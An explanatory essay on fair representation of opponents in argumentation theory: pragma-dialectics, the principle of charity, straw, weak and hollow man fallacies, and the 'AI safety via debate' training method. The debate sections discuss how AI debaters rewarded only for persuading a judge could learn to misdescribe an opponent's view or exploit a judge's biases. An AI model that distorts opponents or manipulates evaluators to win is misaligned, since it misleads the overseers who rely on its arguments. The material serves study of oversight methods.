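# Fair representation of an opponent's view: the rules of critical discussion, the principle of charity and AI debate

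## What is a critical discussion, and how does AI debate differ from one?

Representing an opponent's view fairly means restating accurately what the opponent holds and why, before criticising it. Argumentation theory, the field that studies how people use reasons to deal with disagreement, treats this as one of several duties that arguers owe each other. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst described those duties in detail in pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation they began developing in Amsterdam in the 1970s. Philosophers have approached the same duty through the principle of charity, the norm that when a text allows several readings, one should prefer a reading that makes its author reasonable. Since 2018 the subject has also concerned AI safety researchers, some of whom propose training AI systems by having two of them argue before a judge and rewarding the one that persuades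 the judge.

For example, two debaters might disagree about whether a city should close its centre to private cars. Debater A says: "Close it to private cars on weekdays, with exemptions for residents and disabled drivers, because the air there breaks the legal limit and because streets would be safer." Debater B opposes this. Misstating A's proposal would have different consequences for B in a critical discussion than in an AI debate.

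### The critical discussion

The central model of pragma-dialectics is the critical discussion, an ideal exchange in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. The protagonist puts forward a standpoint and must defend it if asked, and the antagonist doubts the standpoint and criticises the defence. The model is a standard for judging real arguments. In *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice*, van Eemeren and Garssen tell their students that real arguments differ from the model by definition. They also teach students to ignore motives, such as those a party might have because they cycle to work or own a car park. Students should consider only the position each party has publicly taken and the obligations that come with it.

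B could oppose A in two ways, which Visser, Bex and colleagues (2011) distinguish in *Correspondence between the pragma-dialectical discussion model and the argument interchange format*. If B merely doubts that the city should close its centre, only A has a standpoint to defend. If B holds the opposite standpoint, that the city should leave the centre open, A and B must each defend their view when asked. The first case, which is simpler, is enough to show how the four stages work.

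In the confrontation stage, the parties bring their disagreement into the open when A makes the proposal and B casts doubt on it. It can take some work to establish exactly what they disagree about. If B would accept a weekday closure and objects only that the exemptions leave out hospital visitors, the two disagree about much less than they may have thought.

In the opening stage, A and B agree on some premises, how A may defend and B may attack, what will count as success, and who plays which role. For instance, they might agree to trust the city's own monitoring stations and to treat a breach of the legal limit as a reason for the city to act. Neither may reopen these agreements during the discussion. If they agree on too little, they have no reason to go on. People in ordinary conversation usually leave this stage unspoken, so anyone analysing their argument has to reconstruct it.

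Most of what people normally call arguing happens in the argumentation stage, where A gives reasons and B tests them. B can ask what A means, deny that a reason is true, or grant the reason and deny that it supports the closure. If B denies that the air breaks the limit, the parties check whether they accepted that claim at the outset. If they did not, they use whatever method they agreed on for checking facts, or hold a smaller discussion about that claim alone. B might instead accept the readings and reply that cleaner buses would solve the problem without a closure. A has offered two reasons, and if A means each to suffice by itself, then on van Eemeren and Garssen's account the standpoint survives the loss of one. A could therefore still defend the closure on the grounds of air quality even if B showed that the streets would be no safer.

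In the concluding stage the parties establish the result. They resolve the difference only if A gives up the standpoint or B gives up the doubt. If A retracts, B has not shown that the city should leave its centre open, which would take another discussion. Even after a resolution, either party may raise a new doubt. Ten rules govern conduct across the stages, and one forbids attacking a standpoint that the other party never put forward.

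In the model, the power to end the disagreement lies with the two people who disagree, so neither can settle it by distorting the other's view. If B attacks a plan to ban all cars on all days, A has no reason to retract the plan A actually proposed. If A answers an objection B never made, B still has the original doubt.

### Quarrels and contests

Other kinds of exchange have other incentives. In 1995, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types by the situation that gives rise to them and the goals people pursue in them. Walton describes the types in *Informal Logic* roughly as follows.

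| Type of dialogue | Starting point | What each party tries to do | What the exchange is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A conflict of opinions | Win the other party over | Settling or clarifying the issue |
| Inquiry | A need for proof | Find and check evidence | Proving or disproving a hypothesis |
| Negotiation | A conflict of interests | Get what it most wants | A deal both can live with |
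| Information-seeking | Missing information | Obtain or supply it | Passing information on |
| Deliberation | A practical choice | Fit its goals and actions to those of others | Choosing the best available course |
| Eristic | A personal conflict | Hit out at the other in words | Exposing what lies beneath the conflict |

The critical discussion belongs in the first row. So does the dispute about the city centre, although it concerns what to do, as dialogues in the fifth row do. Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, points out that people often argue about policies they have no power to adopt, and he counts such arguments as persuasion about an action. The classification affects what A owes B, because people deliberating together must share their information and preferences, whereas a party to a persuasion dialogue presents only the information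 that helps its own case.

A quarrel is a type of eristic dialogue. In *About Old and New Dialectic*, Krabbe and van Laar (2007) distinguish it from the eristic discussion, a battle of wits in which each side tries to look cleverer. A quarrel can help the parties understand each other's feelings better. But each aims to hurt the other by any means available, and an obvious way to do that is to distort what the other said.

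The table has no row for the contest before an audience. Walton ranks it a step above the quarrel, because a third party who is not under attack decides the outcome and procedural rules set who speaks and for how long. He still thinks it is a poor guide to reasonable argument, because contestants aim to impress the audience or the referee and it is good tactics to use a fallacy that does so.

Jørgensen and Kock (1998), two Danish rhetoricians, disagree with part of this in *The Rhetorical Audience In Public Debate*. They call the critical discussion "dialogic" and public debate "trialogic", because debaters address each other in order to win over someone else. They see nothing wrong with a debate between two politicians who will never persuade each other, provided that someone in the audience might still change sides. Their evidence comes from televised Danish debates in which a hundred representative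 jurors voted. In one of them, a debater won 14 undecided votes and only one from the opposing camp, while her opponent won five undecided votes and nine from her camp. From observations like these, they hypothesise that debaters who win undecided votes tend to attribute extra positions to the opponent and attack the opponent's weakest arguments. Debaters who shift committed voters tend to concede that the opponent has weighty arguments and then try to show that their own weigh more. Nine votes in one debate prove little, but if the hypothesis is right, playing to an audience does not always reward distortion, and a good deal depends on which members of the audience a debater needs.

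A contest differs from a critical discussion in that a contestant need only persuade a third party. A can argue from premises that the judge accepts, whereas a critical discussion requires premises that B accepts. If B protests that A has misdescribed B's view, the protest counts only if the judge believes it. An audience can also improve matters. Walton observes that a speaker who cannot defend their own claim when challenged looks weak to onlookers, who may give the victory to the other side.

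### AI debate as a training method

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* to train AI systems using a contest of this kind. Developers can train a system by asking people which of its outputs are good, but this fails when a task is too complicated for people to judge unaided. Debate adds a second system that is rewarded for pointing out what the human judge would otherwise miss.

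In the simplest version of AI debate, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater learns to maximise its probability of winning. The two can be copies of a single model, which keeps them evenly matched. Because human judges are expensive, another model can learn to predict their verdicts and replace them in most debates. After training, a user can ask for an answer without running a debate.

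The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. Where it is, they hope that training will lead both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Their clearest example is a count of prime numbers. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, far too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

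A result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, generalizes this idea. Let H be a judge that quickly returns a yes or a no. If one system answers a question q with a single statement x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which ask whether some x exists that the judge would approve. These are the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If an opponent then replies with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which asks whether some x exists that the judge would approve whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another step. If the number of turns can grow moderately (as a polynomial) with the length of the question, perfect play can lead a suitable judge to the right verdict on every problem in PSPACE. That class contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer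 scientists believe it is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. The proof also relies on a judge chosen to fit the problem, and nobody can tailor a human judge in that way.

Compared with a critical discussion, the game has some strange rules. A debater that changes its answer halfway through loses, whereas retraction is one of the two proper ways to end a critical discussion. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they care about the end of training, when both debaters should already have found their best arguments. A debater can also win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. Irving and colleagues need this rule to keep debates short. In the city centre example, however, B could ignore the argument about air, show that the streets would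 be no safer, and win, although in a critical discussion the argument about air could be enough to support A's standpoint. Irving and colleagues recognise this problem in cases that combine several pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it.

"AI safety via debate" also stresses that no player has to lie. Competitive debaters and lawyers argue the side they are given, but these debaters choose their own answers, and no player earns a reward for defending something false when the truth would win. The paper's experiments removed this freedom. In the main one, programs debated images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels that the two players revealed in turn. One player had to argue for the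 correct digit and the other for a wrong one that it named in advance. Shown six pixels picked at random, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time; when the players picked the six, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The roles were fixed because, if honesty beats every lie in such a test, a debater free to choose should learn to be honest. But the players could only reveal pixels, and the rules did not let them falsify those, so the experiment could not show what happens when a debater misdescribes its opponent.

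Most later experiments also assign sides. A debater assigned the weaker side cannot concede and still do well, as a protagonist in a critical discussion can, because it earns the reward only by persuading the judge.

Beth Barnes tested debate rules at OpenAI with people playing the debaters. She told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side raised the criticisms that mattered. She also agreed with him that an invalid argument can convince people and called this a real problem, but she thought careful rules could fix many of the faults that people first think of.

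### When there is no answer key

An experimenter can check whether the judge was right about digits and prime numbers, because the image has a correct label and the number is either prime or not. Questions of value and strategy lack this check, and the question about the city centre combines fact, strategy and value. Measurements can show whether the air breaks the legal limit. Whether a closure would make the streets safer is a forecast, and even afterwards nobody can observe the same city in the same years with its centre open. How much cleaner air should count against the convenience of people who drive in from the suburbs is a question of value, which measurement cannot settle.

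The Amsterdam theorists apply the critical discussion to value judgements and practical proposals as well as to facts. Walton's example of a topic for persuasion dialogue is whether socialism is the best form of government. He expects no conclusive proof on that topic, only a weighing of the arguments on both sides and, at best, a plausible commitment to one of them. That is a reasonable aim for two people trying to understand a disagreement, but it is not enough when debate is used to train AI, because the reward depends on the judge's verdict whether the judge weighed the arguments well or badly.

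Irving and colleagues remark that one can easily believe debate works for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where a judge may start with a mistaken moral sentiment and never leave it. They cite belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They suggest testing debate on a subject where people's unaided answers are prone to bias, to see whether two or three steps of debate reduce that bias. The test needs an independent way to recognise the bias, which is hard to find when reasonable people disagree about the values themselves.

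The halving trick that exposes a false count of primes also works less well. Irving and colleagues note that a debate follows one line of argument down to a single point, while many judgements depend on combining several lines. Their method works when these combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they do not know whether it works otherwise. In the city centre case, A and B could follow the air quality argument down to one reading from one station, agree on that reading, and be no closer to agreeing about the cars.

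The central claim about lies does not offer much protection either. A can propose the closure, and B can oppose it, without saying anything false about air, accidents or traffic. Neither has been assigned to lie, as one debater was in the digit game. B could, however, tell the judge that A wants to keep disabled drivers out of the centre. Anyone can see that this is wrong, without knowing what the city should do, by comparing it with A's own words, which include the exemption.

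## What do the ten rules for critical discussion require?

If B made the same remark in a critical discussion, telling A that A wants to keep disabled drivers out of the centre, B would break the third of van Eemeren and Grootendorst's ten rules for such discussions. The rules apply from the first disagreement until someone gives way, and four of them limit what one party may say about the other's view. The table below restates in plain words the rules as given in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels, 2009), with a fallacy that breaks each one.

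| Rule | What it asks of the parties | A fallacy that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | Let each other put forward any standpoint and doubt any standpoint | Threatening the other party, or attacking the person to silence them (*ad hominem*) |
| 2. Obligation to defend | Defend your standpoint if the other party asks you to | Shifting the burden of proof ("Show me that I'm wrong") |
| 3. Standpoint | Attack only a standpoint that the other party has put forward | Straw man |
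| 4. Relevance | Defend a standpoint with arguments, and with arguments that bear on it | Arguing for some other claim, or stirring emotions in place of arguing |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | Attribute no false assumptions to the other party, and answer for your own unstated ones | Exaggerating an assumption the other party left unstated |
| 6. Starting point | Do not invent an agreed premise or deny a real one | Begging the question, which means assuming the very claim in dispute |
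| 7. Validity | Use only logically valid reasoning where you present it as logically conclusive | Treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one |
| 8. Argument scheme | In all other reasoning, use a suitable pattern of argument and apply it correctly | Slippery slope, false analogy, appeal to popularity |
| 9. Concluding | Give up a standpoint after a failed defence, and give up doubt after a successful one | Treating a failure to prove a claim as proof of the opposite (*ad ignorantiam*) |
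| 10. Language use | Speak clearly, and do not deliberately misread the other party | Exploiting an ambiguity |

Rule 7 covers arguments whose reasoning is spelled out in full, and rule 8 covers the rest, which includes most everyday arguments. Rule 8 requires the proper use of argument schemes, the standard patterns that connect a reason to a standpoint. A's forecast that a closure would make the streets safer is a causal argument, so B may ask whether closing streets has that effect. If A pointed instead to another city that had closed its centre, the argument would rest on an analogy, and B could ask whether the two cities are alike in the relevant ways. Both schemes are legitimate, but a party breaks the rule by using a scheme that the two did not agree to accept or by applying an accepted one badly.

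Under Rule 9, if A defends the closure successfully, B must drop the doubt, but A may not claim that this proves the standpoint true. The defence relied on premises that B conceded, and someone who concedes less might still reject the standpoint.

### What B may not say about A

The standpoint rule forbids B to attack "A's plan to ban cars from the centre", because A proposed a closure on weekdays with two exemptions. If B raises a strong objection about weekday commuters, A may not start defending a Sunday closure as though that had been the original proposal. According to van Eemeren and colleagues, the rule prohibits distorting the original standpoint "in any way whatsoever". When B distorts A's standpoint, the result is a straw man, which can take several forms.

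The unexpressed-premise rule deals with what A left unsaid. A's first reason is that the air breaks the legal limit, and something must connect that reason to a weekday closure. In *The Logical Perspective in Pragma-dialectics*, the argumentation theorist Hubert Marraud (2024) describes how van Eemeren and Grootendorst find the missing link. An analyst first writes down the bare connection, "If the air breaks the legal limit, the city should close the centre to private cars on weekdays," which adds nothing to A's existing commitments. The analyst then generalises it as far as possible without loading A with an implausible commitment, which gives something like "A city should restrict traffic wherever the air breaks the legal limit." B may hold A to that premise and attack it, and A may not disown it. B may not say that A puts clean air above every other interest, because that exaggerates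 the premise. This rule is harder to enforce than the standpoint rule, because A's own words show what A proposed, while two careful analysts might generalise A's unstated premise to different degrees.

Under the starting-point rule, B may not go back on what the two agreed in the opening stage, so B cannot reject the city's monitoring stations once the readings favour A. B also may not invent a concession, for instance by saying "A and I both accept that the closure would ruin the shops" when A has not accepted this. A false concession misrepresents A just as a false standpoint does, and it may do more damage because a party can build a conclusive case on premises that the other has conceded.

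The language-use rule covers everything A says, including the reasons. If A exempts "residents" from a closure and plainly means people who live in the centre, B may not take the word to mean everyone who lives anywhere in the city and then mock a closure that exempts most drivers. A has to say where the centre ends. Otherwise the two may argue over a boundary on which they agree, which van Eemeren and colleagues call a "pseudo-difference", or think they agree because each understands a word differently, which they call a "pseudo-resolution".

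The wording of this last rule has weakened over time. In the 1996 version, which Hans Hansen (2002) quotes in *The Rabbit In The Hat*, a party "must interpret the other party's formulations as carefully and accurately as possible". The later version forbids only deliberate misinterpretation. A careless misreading breaks the 1996 version but perhaps not the later one, although van Eemeren and colleagues still expect each party to make "a real effort" to avoid misreading the other. The word "deliberately" also fits badly with a theory in which analysts are supposed to leave motives alone, since nobody can tell B's intentions from a transcript. The older wording is more useful for deciding whether B represented A fairly.

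ICAR's *Rules*, an entry in an online dictionary of argumentation, reproduces seven rules of "honorable controversy" that the American logician Levi Hedge published in 1838. One of them directly addresses a case that the ten rules cover only indirectly. It forbids attributing the consequences of a doctrine to the people who hold it unless they "expressly" avow them. Under this rule, B may object that the closure would bankrupt the shops, but may not say that A is content to see that happen.

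The later versions of the four rules are all prohibitions. They forbid B to say false things about A's view, but they do not require B to restate that view, or even to mention that A gave a second reason.

### The longer list, and fallacies as broken rules

The ten rules are a short version of a more technical code. According to Gascón's *Brothers in arms*, van Eemeren and Grootendorst began in 1984 with seventeen rules, which specified in detail what each party may, must and must not do and when each has succeeded. In 1992 they presented a list of ten as the rules that a fallacy breaks. Their *Rules for a critical discussion* (2003) reduced the seventeen to fifteen, and the same book keeps the ten, slightly revised, as a simple code for practical use.

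The longer list of fifteen rules includes procedures that the short one omits. One rule, for example, requires the parties to agree before they start arguing on how one may defend and the other may attack, and forbids them to question that agreement until the discussion ends. The philosopher Frank Zenker remarks in *Why Study The Overlap Between "Ought" And "Is" Anyways* (2010) that it is unclear in detail how the two lists correspond. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst say explicitly that people need the rules to resolve a disagreement on its merits, but may obey every rule and still fail to resolve it.

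Van Eemeren and Grootendorst define a fallacy as a move in a discussion that breaks at least one of the rules and so makes it harder for the parties to resolve their difference. They believe that every traditional fallacy fits this system. Gascón quotes them as adding that an exception would not by itself discredit the theory, because nobody should treat the traditional list as "a sacrosanct gift from heaven".

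On this definition, whether a move is fallacious depends on when a party makes it. If A cites a traffic engineer, B may question the engineer's competence, because that tests an argument from authority. But if B responds to A's opening proposal by calling A incompetent, B is trying to deprive A of the right to make it, which breaks the freedom rule. The definition also adds fallacies to the traditional list, such as declaring a subject taboo. Van Eemeren and colleagues say that the rules apply only insofar as an exchange really aims to resolve a difference of opinion on its merits, so a critic who accuses a debater of a fallacy first has to show that the debate had that aim.

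### Do people accept the rules?

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst offer two grounds for the rules. The first, problem validity, is that the rules help people resolve disagreements on the merits. Theorists defend this claim by argument. The second, conventional validity, is that the people who argue accept the rules. This claim requires empirical research. Problem validity takes priority, since there is little point in asking whether people accept rules that do not work.

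To investigate the second, van Eemeren and colleagues ran experiments over nearly fifteen years. They wrote dialogues of two to four turns in which the last turn either broke a rule or did not, and participants rated how reasonable that turn was from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). They did not ask people directly whether they accept the rules, because someone who has never met the technical notion of a standpoint cannot give a meaningful answer, and because people may endorse a rule in the abstract but ignore it in a particular case. Most participants were secondary school pupils aged 15 or 16, and a typical study had about fifty. The researchers reasoned that participants who rated fallacious turns below the midpoint of 4 and sound turns above it were judging by norms compatible with the rules.

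The averages below come from the book and from the review that Zenker wrote for the journal *Cogency* (2010).

| Fallacious move | Rule it breaks | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the burden of proof | Obligation to defend | 2.37 |
| Treating a failed proof as proof of the opposite | Concluding | 2.56 |
| Appeal to popularity | Argument scheme | 2.77 |
| Direct personal attack | Freedom | 2.91 |
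| Calling one's standpoint self-evident to avoid defending it | Obligation to defend | 3.04 |
| False analogy | Argument scheme | 3.14 |
| Slippery slope | Argument scheme | 3.31 |
| Casting suspicion on the other party's motives | Freedom | 3.89 |
| Dismissing the other party as inconsistent (*tu quoque*) | Freedom | 4.45 |

Participants rated sound moves higher. When speakers gave a personal guarantee in place of a defence, the move scored 3.29 if phrased as a promise and 2.77 if phrased as a directive, while the sound counterparts scored 5.18 and 5.14. The charge of inconsistency is the exception in the table, because participants on average found it slightly reasonable. However, its rating fell to 3.66 in a scientific discussion where the instructions stressed that being right matters more than winning people over.

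The order of the three personal attacks was the same in four Dutch replications, one of them with bank employees, who judged the fallacies more harshly than the pupils did. It was broadly the same in England, Germany, Spain and Indonesia, although Zenker's review in *Cogency* notes that participants outside the Netherlands did not clearly separate the last two rows. Individuals disagreed a good deal, which the averages do not show. Many participants also struggled to say what was wrong with a move they had marked down, and in one study barely a third could state the rule that the speaker had broken.

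The experiment on taboos, which bears directly on questions of value, used topics on which participants already held strong views. Participants who agreed with a standpoint judged attacks on it less reasonable than participants who disagreed, whether or not the attack contained a fallacy. A judge who favours the closure may therefore find B unfair even when B has described A's proposal exactly, and a judge who opposes it may let a distortion pass.

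The straw man was not among the twenty fallacies in these experiments. Van Eemeren and colleagues tested one rule from each stage of the discussion (the freedom, obligation-to-defend, argument-scheme and concluding rules) and left out all four of the rules that protect A from misrepresentation. The book's conclusion that ordinary judgements correspond "to a rather large degree" with the theory therefore does not directly show whether people object when someone distorts an opponent's view. Zenker suggests using the same method on the untested rules, and a straw man would fit easily into a short dialogue. The result would still overstate how well real audiences notice straw men, because a participant who has just read A's proposal can see that B has changed it, whereas a listener who hears only B cannot.

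Zenker also doubts what the experiments can show about the theory. Van Eemeren and colleagues themselves say that the data can neither prove nor refute the claim that the rules help to resolve disagreements, since how people argue does not show how they ought to argue. Zenker therefore asks why it should matter whether people accept the rules before learning them, since anyone who understands what the rules are for would have reason enough to accept them. He concludes that the experiments are useful chiefly for showing which norms people apply without training. His colleague Lotte van Poppel suggested to him that a theory meant to improve argument in practice would have less chance of doing so if ordinary people rejected its norms. Zenker sets this aside, but it matters more when a third party has to apply the rules, because a judge who sees nothing wrong in a breach will not penalise it.

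### Who can follow the rules

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst call the rules first-order conditions for a critical discussion, and the rules presuppose second- and third-order conditions. Second-order conditions concern the participants' state of mind. Participants must be motivated to discuss critically and able to reason validly, follow several lines of argument and weigh those that point in different directions. Third-order conditions concern the social setting, which must leave people free to speak and to change their minds. A father who can punish his child for disagreeing does not provide that setting, even if he argues politely.

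Well-meaning people can fail to meet the second-order conditions. Gascón cites an experiment on belief bias in which participants had to say whether a conclusion followed from its premises. In the experiment, 71% accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, but only 56% accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable one. Someone with this bias can misapply rules 7 and 8 while sincerely trying to follow them. Gascón therefore wants to supplement the rules with an account of the virtues that arguers need, such as intellectual humility.

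A party rewarded for winning may reason well, but it has no incentive to let a good argument from the other side change the outcome, so it lacks the motivation that the second-order conditions require. An AI debater with an assigned side also fails the third-order conditions, because the format gives it no way to concede without losing. Pragma-dialecticians hold that only people who meet the higher-order conditions can be required, as a matter of reasonableness, to follow the rules. Anyone who wants AI debaters to respect the standpoint rule therefore has to give them another reason to do so.

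Marraud distinguishes rhetorical from dialectical rules by the reasons for following them. Speakers follow a rhetorical rule because it is to their advantage. For example, they open a speech with a summary of the main points because an audience that knows what is coming listens more willingly. A dialectical rule is a convention that organises an exchange for critical purposes, and it binds speakers even when breaking it would be to their advantage. Marraud separates the reason for having such a rule from a participant's reason for following it. On his account, there should be a rule that people defend their standpoints on request because it helps to resolve disagreements, but a participant in the middle of a discussion should follow it because they agreed to.

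A debater trained only on the judge's verdict learns rhetorical rules. It may still learn to restate its opponent accurately, if accuracy impresses the judge. Something like this would happen in televised debates if Jørgensen and Kock are right in their hypothesis that speakers win over committed opponents by conceding the weight of their arguments. But the debater would be accurate only as long as that helped it win, and would have no reason to continue if it found a distortion that worked better.

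### Where do the rules get their authority?

Hansen starts from an old difficulty: anyone who justifies a claim must give reasons for their reasons without end, argue in a circle, or stop somewhere arbitrary. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst respond by giving up final justification. Following Karl Popper, they regard a view as reasonable to the degree that it survives criticism, and they use the critical discussion to organise that criticism. The rules of the discussion then need support of their own. They say their best test of the rules' problem validity is that the rules exclude the classical fallacies.

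Gascón, following E. O. Popa, objects that this test is circular, because if a fallacy is by definition a breach of the rules, the rules will always exclude fallacies. The objection defeats the test, but not every argument for the rules. The standpoint rule can be defended without calling anything a fallacy, because A and B cannot settle their disagreement by discussing a proposal neither of them made.

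Hansen supports the rules differently, by restating them as rights. He borrows from moral philosophy the idea that rights come with duties, and argues that the right to cast doubt on a standpoint, which the freedom rule grants B, carries a duty to aim the doubt at the standpoint A actually advanced. Duties can also bring rights. If rule 9 obliges B to give way to a successful defence, B is entitled to premises that B accepts, to the unstated parts of A's argument and to clear language. Hansen derives the other eight rules from the first and the ninth this way, though he admits that those two still need a defence. On his account, B must represent A's standpoint accurately to have the right to criticise it, which is a stronger reason for accuracy than courtesy.

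The other possible source of authority is acceptance, which Gascón thinks van Eemeren and Grootendorst are wrong to leave to individual discussants. Their technical rules let each pair decide which argument schemes to allow, so a pair could adopt bizarre rules and be bound by them until the discussion ended. Gascón would instead ground the rules in a society's evolving practice of argument, which discussants inherit and cannot cancel between themselves. This would strengthen the standpoint rule's authority, since two people who agreed to distort each other's views would be arguing badly by ordinary standards, but it would also make that authority depend on a tradition that could change.

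### Is resolving disagreement the right aim?

Harvey Siegel and John Biro object to the goal of resolving disagreements. They imagine two white racists discussing whether to vote for a black candidate. One plans to, but changes his mind when the other reminds him of their shared beliefs about black people. They have resolved their disagreement by rules they both accept, but the conclusion is still unjustified. Bart Garssen and Jan Albert van Laar reply that a theory of argumentation covers how people test views against each other, while assessing the premises is a job for other disciplines. Pragma-dialecticians add that any resolution is provisional.

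Other codes aim at truth instead and have different requirements. Hansen compares the ten rules with eleven that James Johnson published in 1962 for finding out facts. One of Johnson's rules requires arguers to collect all the relevant evidence, including evidence against their own view, but none of the ten rules does.

Marraud's complaint matters more for questions of value. He argues that pragma-dialectics has no adequate account of how to weigh opposing arguments, because it inherits a logic that studies whether a conclusion follows from premises. He proposes a logic of reasons, which would also study how arguments bear on one another. In the city centre case, A's argument about air quality and B's argument about convenience for suburban drivers might both be sound. The rules ensure that each party answers the argument the other actually gave, but they do not determine which argument should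 prevail.

The rules also don't protect people outside the discussion. Suppose A and B both live in the centre and agree in the opening stage that the convenience of suburban drivers counts for nothing. They could then follow all ten rules, describe each other's views perfectly and reach a resolution without anyone arguing the drivers' case.

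## When does restating an opponent become a straw man?

The standpoint rule forbids B to attack a view that A never put forward, so anyone who applies it has to establish which view A did put forward. Walton's *The straw man fallacy* (1996) starts from three conditions in a logic textbook by Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair. B commits the fallacy if B attributes a position to A, A actually holds a different one, and B criticises the attributed position as though A held it. Misquoting someone is not enough, and Walton's example is people who cite Einstein's theory of relativity in support of moral relativism. They misrepresent Einstein only to borrow his authority, whereas someone who uses a straw man misrepresents an opponent in order to refute them.

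The name "straw man" is modern, and the earliest textbook in which Walton found the fallacy is Stuart Chase's *Guides to Straight Thinking* (1956). Aristotle left it off his list of fallacies but came close to describing it. He expected a serious arguer to represent other people's views faithfully. He also advised arguers to gather opinions that resemble the accepted ones, and remarked that someone who cannot attack the position laid down may attack another point. Walton reads such passages as hints at how a dishonest refuter could base a refutation on something that only resembles the other party's view, though he grants that some may describe other fallacies.

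In 1847 the logician Augustus De Morgan described a version of the straw man aimed at groups. Suppose some campaigners for the closure say that the city should close every street where the air breaks the legal limit, and others say that the air on the ring road breaks it. A critic combines the two claims and says that the campaign wants to close the ring road. But the first group may think the air there is within the limit, and the second may not want to close every polluted street, so the critic may be attributing a conclusion to the campaign that none of its members accepts.

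### What A's words commit A to

Walton defines a person's position as all of their commitments, meaning the propositions that their moves in the discussion have bound them to. These commitments do not depend on what the person privately thinks or wants. If A proposes a weekday closure while hoping for a total ban, A is committed only to the weekday closure. B therefore attacks a straw man by arguing against the total ban, even if B has guessed A's hopes correctly. A also cannot escape an objection to the argument about air by saying that it was never A's real reason.

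Walton determines what someone is committed to from the thesis they were supposed to be defending, the qualifications they attached to it, and the detailed record of what they said. In his example, Bob takes a moderate position on pollution laws. Arlene answers that "people like you" want to restore the planet to its state of centuries ago, and concludes that Bob is committed to abolishing private property and industrial manufacturing. She has dropped his qualifications and placed him in a more extreme group, though nothing he said supports either change.

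A critic can also misrepresent how strong an argument was meant to be. If A points to another city where a similar closure worked, A claims only that the two cities are alike in the ways that matter. If B replies that the other city has a river and a different mayor, B treats the comparison as if the cities had to match in every respect.

If A is present, A has the best claim to say what A's position is now, but remains bound by what A said earlier. If A is absent, Walton wants evaluators to keep strictly to the text and give A the benefit of the doubt between competing readings. Sometimes the record does not settle the matter, and then he thinks the verdict should be conditional: if A meant this, B's reply was a straw man, and if A meant that, it was not. Without a record, the two may never be able to settle what was said. AI debate avoids this difficulty, because the judge has a transcript.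 (Formal models of dialogue go further and keep a running list of each party's commitments, called a commitment store.)

Walton stresses that it is reasonable to draw unwelcome implications from an opponent's position. The reasoning in a straw man may even be valid, and the mistake is in the premise about what the opponent believes.

### Distortion, weak man and hollow man

In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin identified a second form of the fallacy. Ribeiro's *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) summarises their distinction. A critic can misrepresent an opponent's argument, or can choose a weak opponent and so misrepresent the state of the whole debate. Aikin and John Casey later called the second form the weak man, and in 2011 they added a third, the hollow man. They describe all three in *Don't Feed The Trolls*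 (2014), and B can commit each against A.

The ordinary form of the straw man is distortion. Suppose A proposes closing only the city centre to private cars, and only on weekdays, with an exemption for disabled drivers. B replies, "A wants to ban cars from the city. How are disabled people meant to reach the hospital?" The question would be a good objection to a total ban, but B's first sentence replaces A's proposal with a different one, so any argument that follows is about the replacement.

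As an example of a weak man, suppose A also claims that the closure would bring more customers to the shops, but offers poor evidence for it. B quotes the claim word for word, shows that the evidence is worthless, and concludes, "So there is no case for the closure." Everything before the conclusion is accurate and fair, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because B hasn't refuted the arguments about air and safety. If B had said only that the claim about shops fails, that would have helped both A and the audience.

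The weak man fits Walton's account of the straw man, even though B attributes nothing to A that A did not say. Walton defines a position as the whole set of commitments, and he describes the straw man as taking a small part of someone's position and treating it as representative. B does this with the argument about shops. *The weak man*, a post on the blog The Non Sequitur, similarly argues that in both forms the critic defeats a weak argument and then claims to have defeated a strong one.

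In the hollow man version, B says, "Some people think that anyone who owns a car is a criminal, and they won't be happy until every garage is bricked up." B names nobody, and nobody involved in the dispute thinks this. Aikin and Casey treat the phrase "some say" as a common sign of the hollow man, because it protects the speaker from the charge of lying about anyone in particular. It also makes the hollow man hard to answer. A can correct a distortion by pointing to the transcript, but if A protests at the remark about garages, A seems to admit that it was about A. The phrase alone doesn't prove that the view is invented, since a speaker may have real people in mind, so it makes sense to ask B who holds it.

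According to Aikin and Casey, each of the three has harmless uses. A music teacher who tells a pupil that her playing sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating in order to help her hear a fault. Ribeiro asks whether philosophy teachers commit the weak man in their ordinary teaching, and Aikin and Casey answer that choosing simple or weak arguments for a class need not mislead anyone. They think these moves become fallacies when the critic uses them to close off an argument too early and to make the opponent look incompetent. (They add that improving an opponent's argument, which they call the iron man, can mislead as well.)

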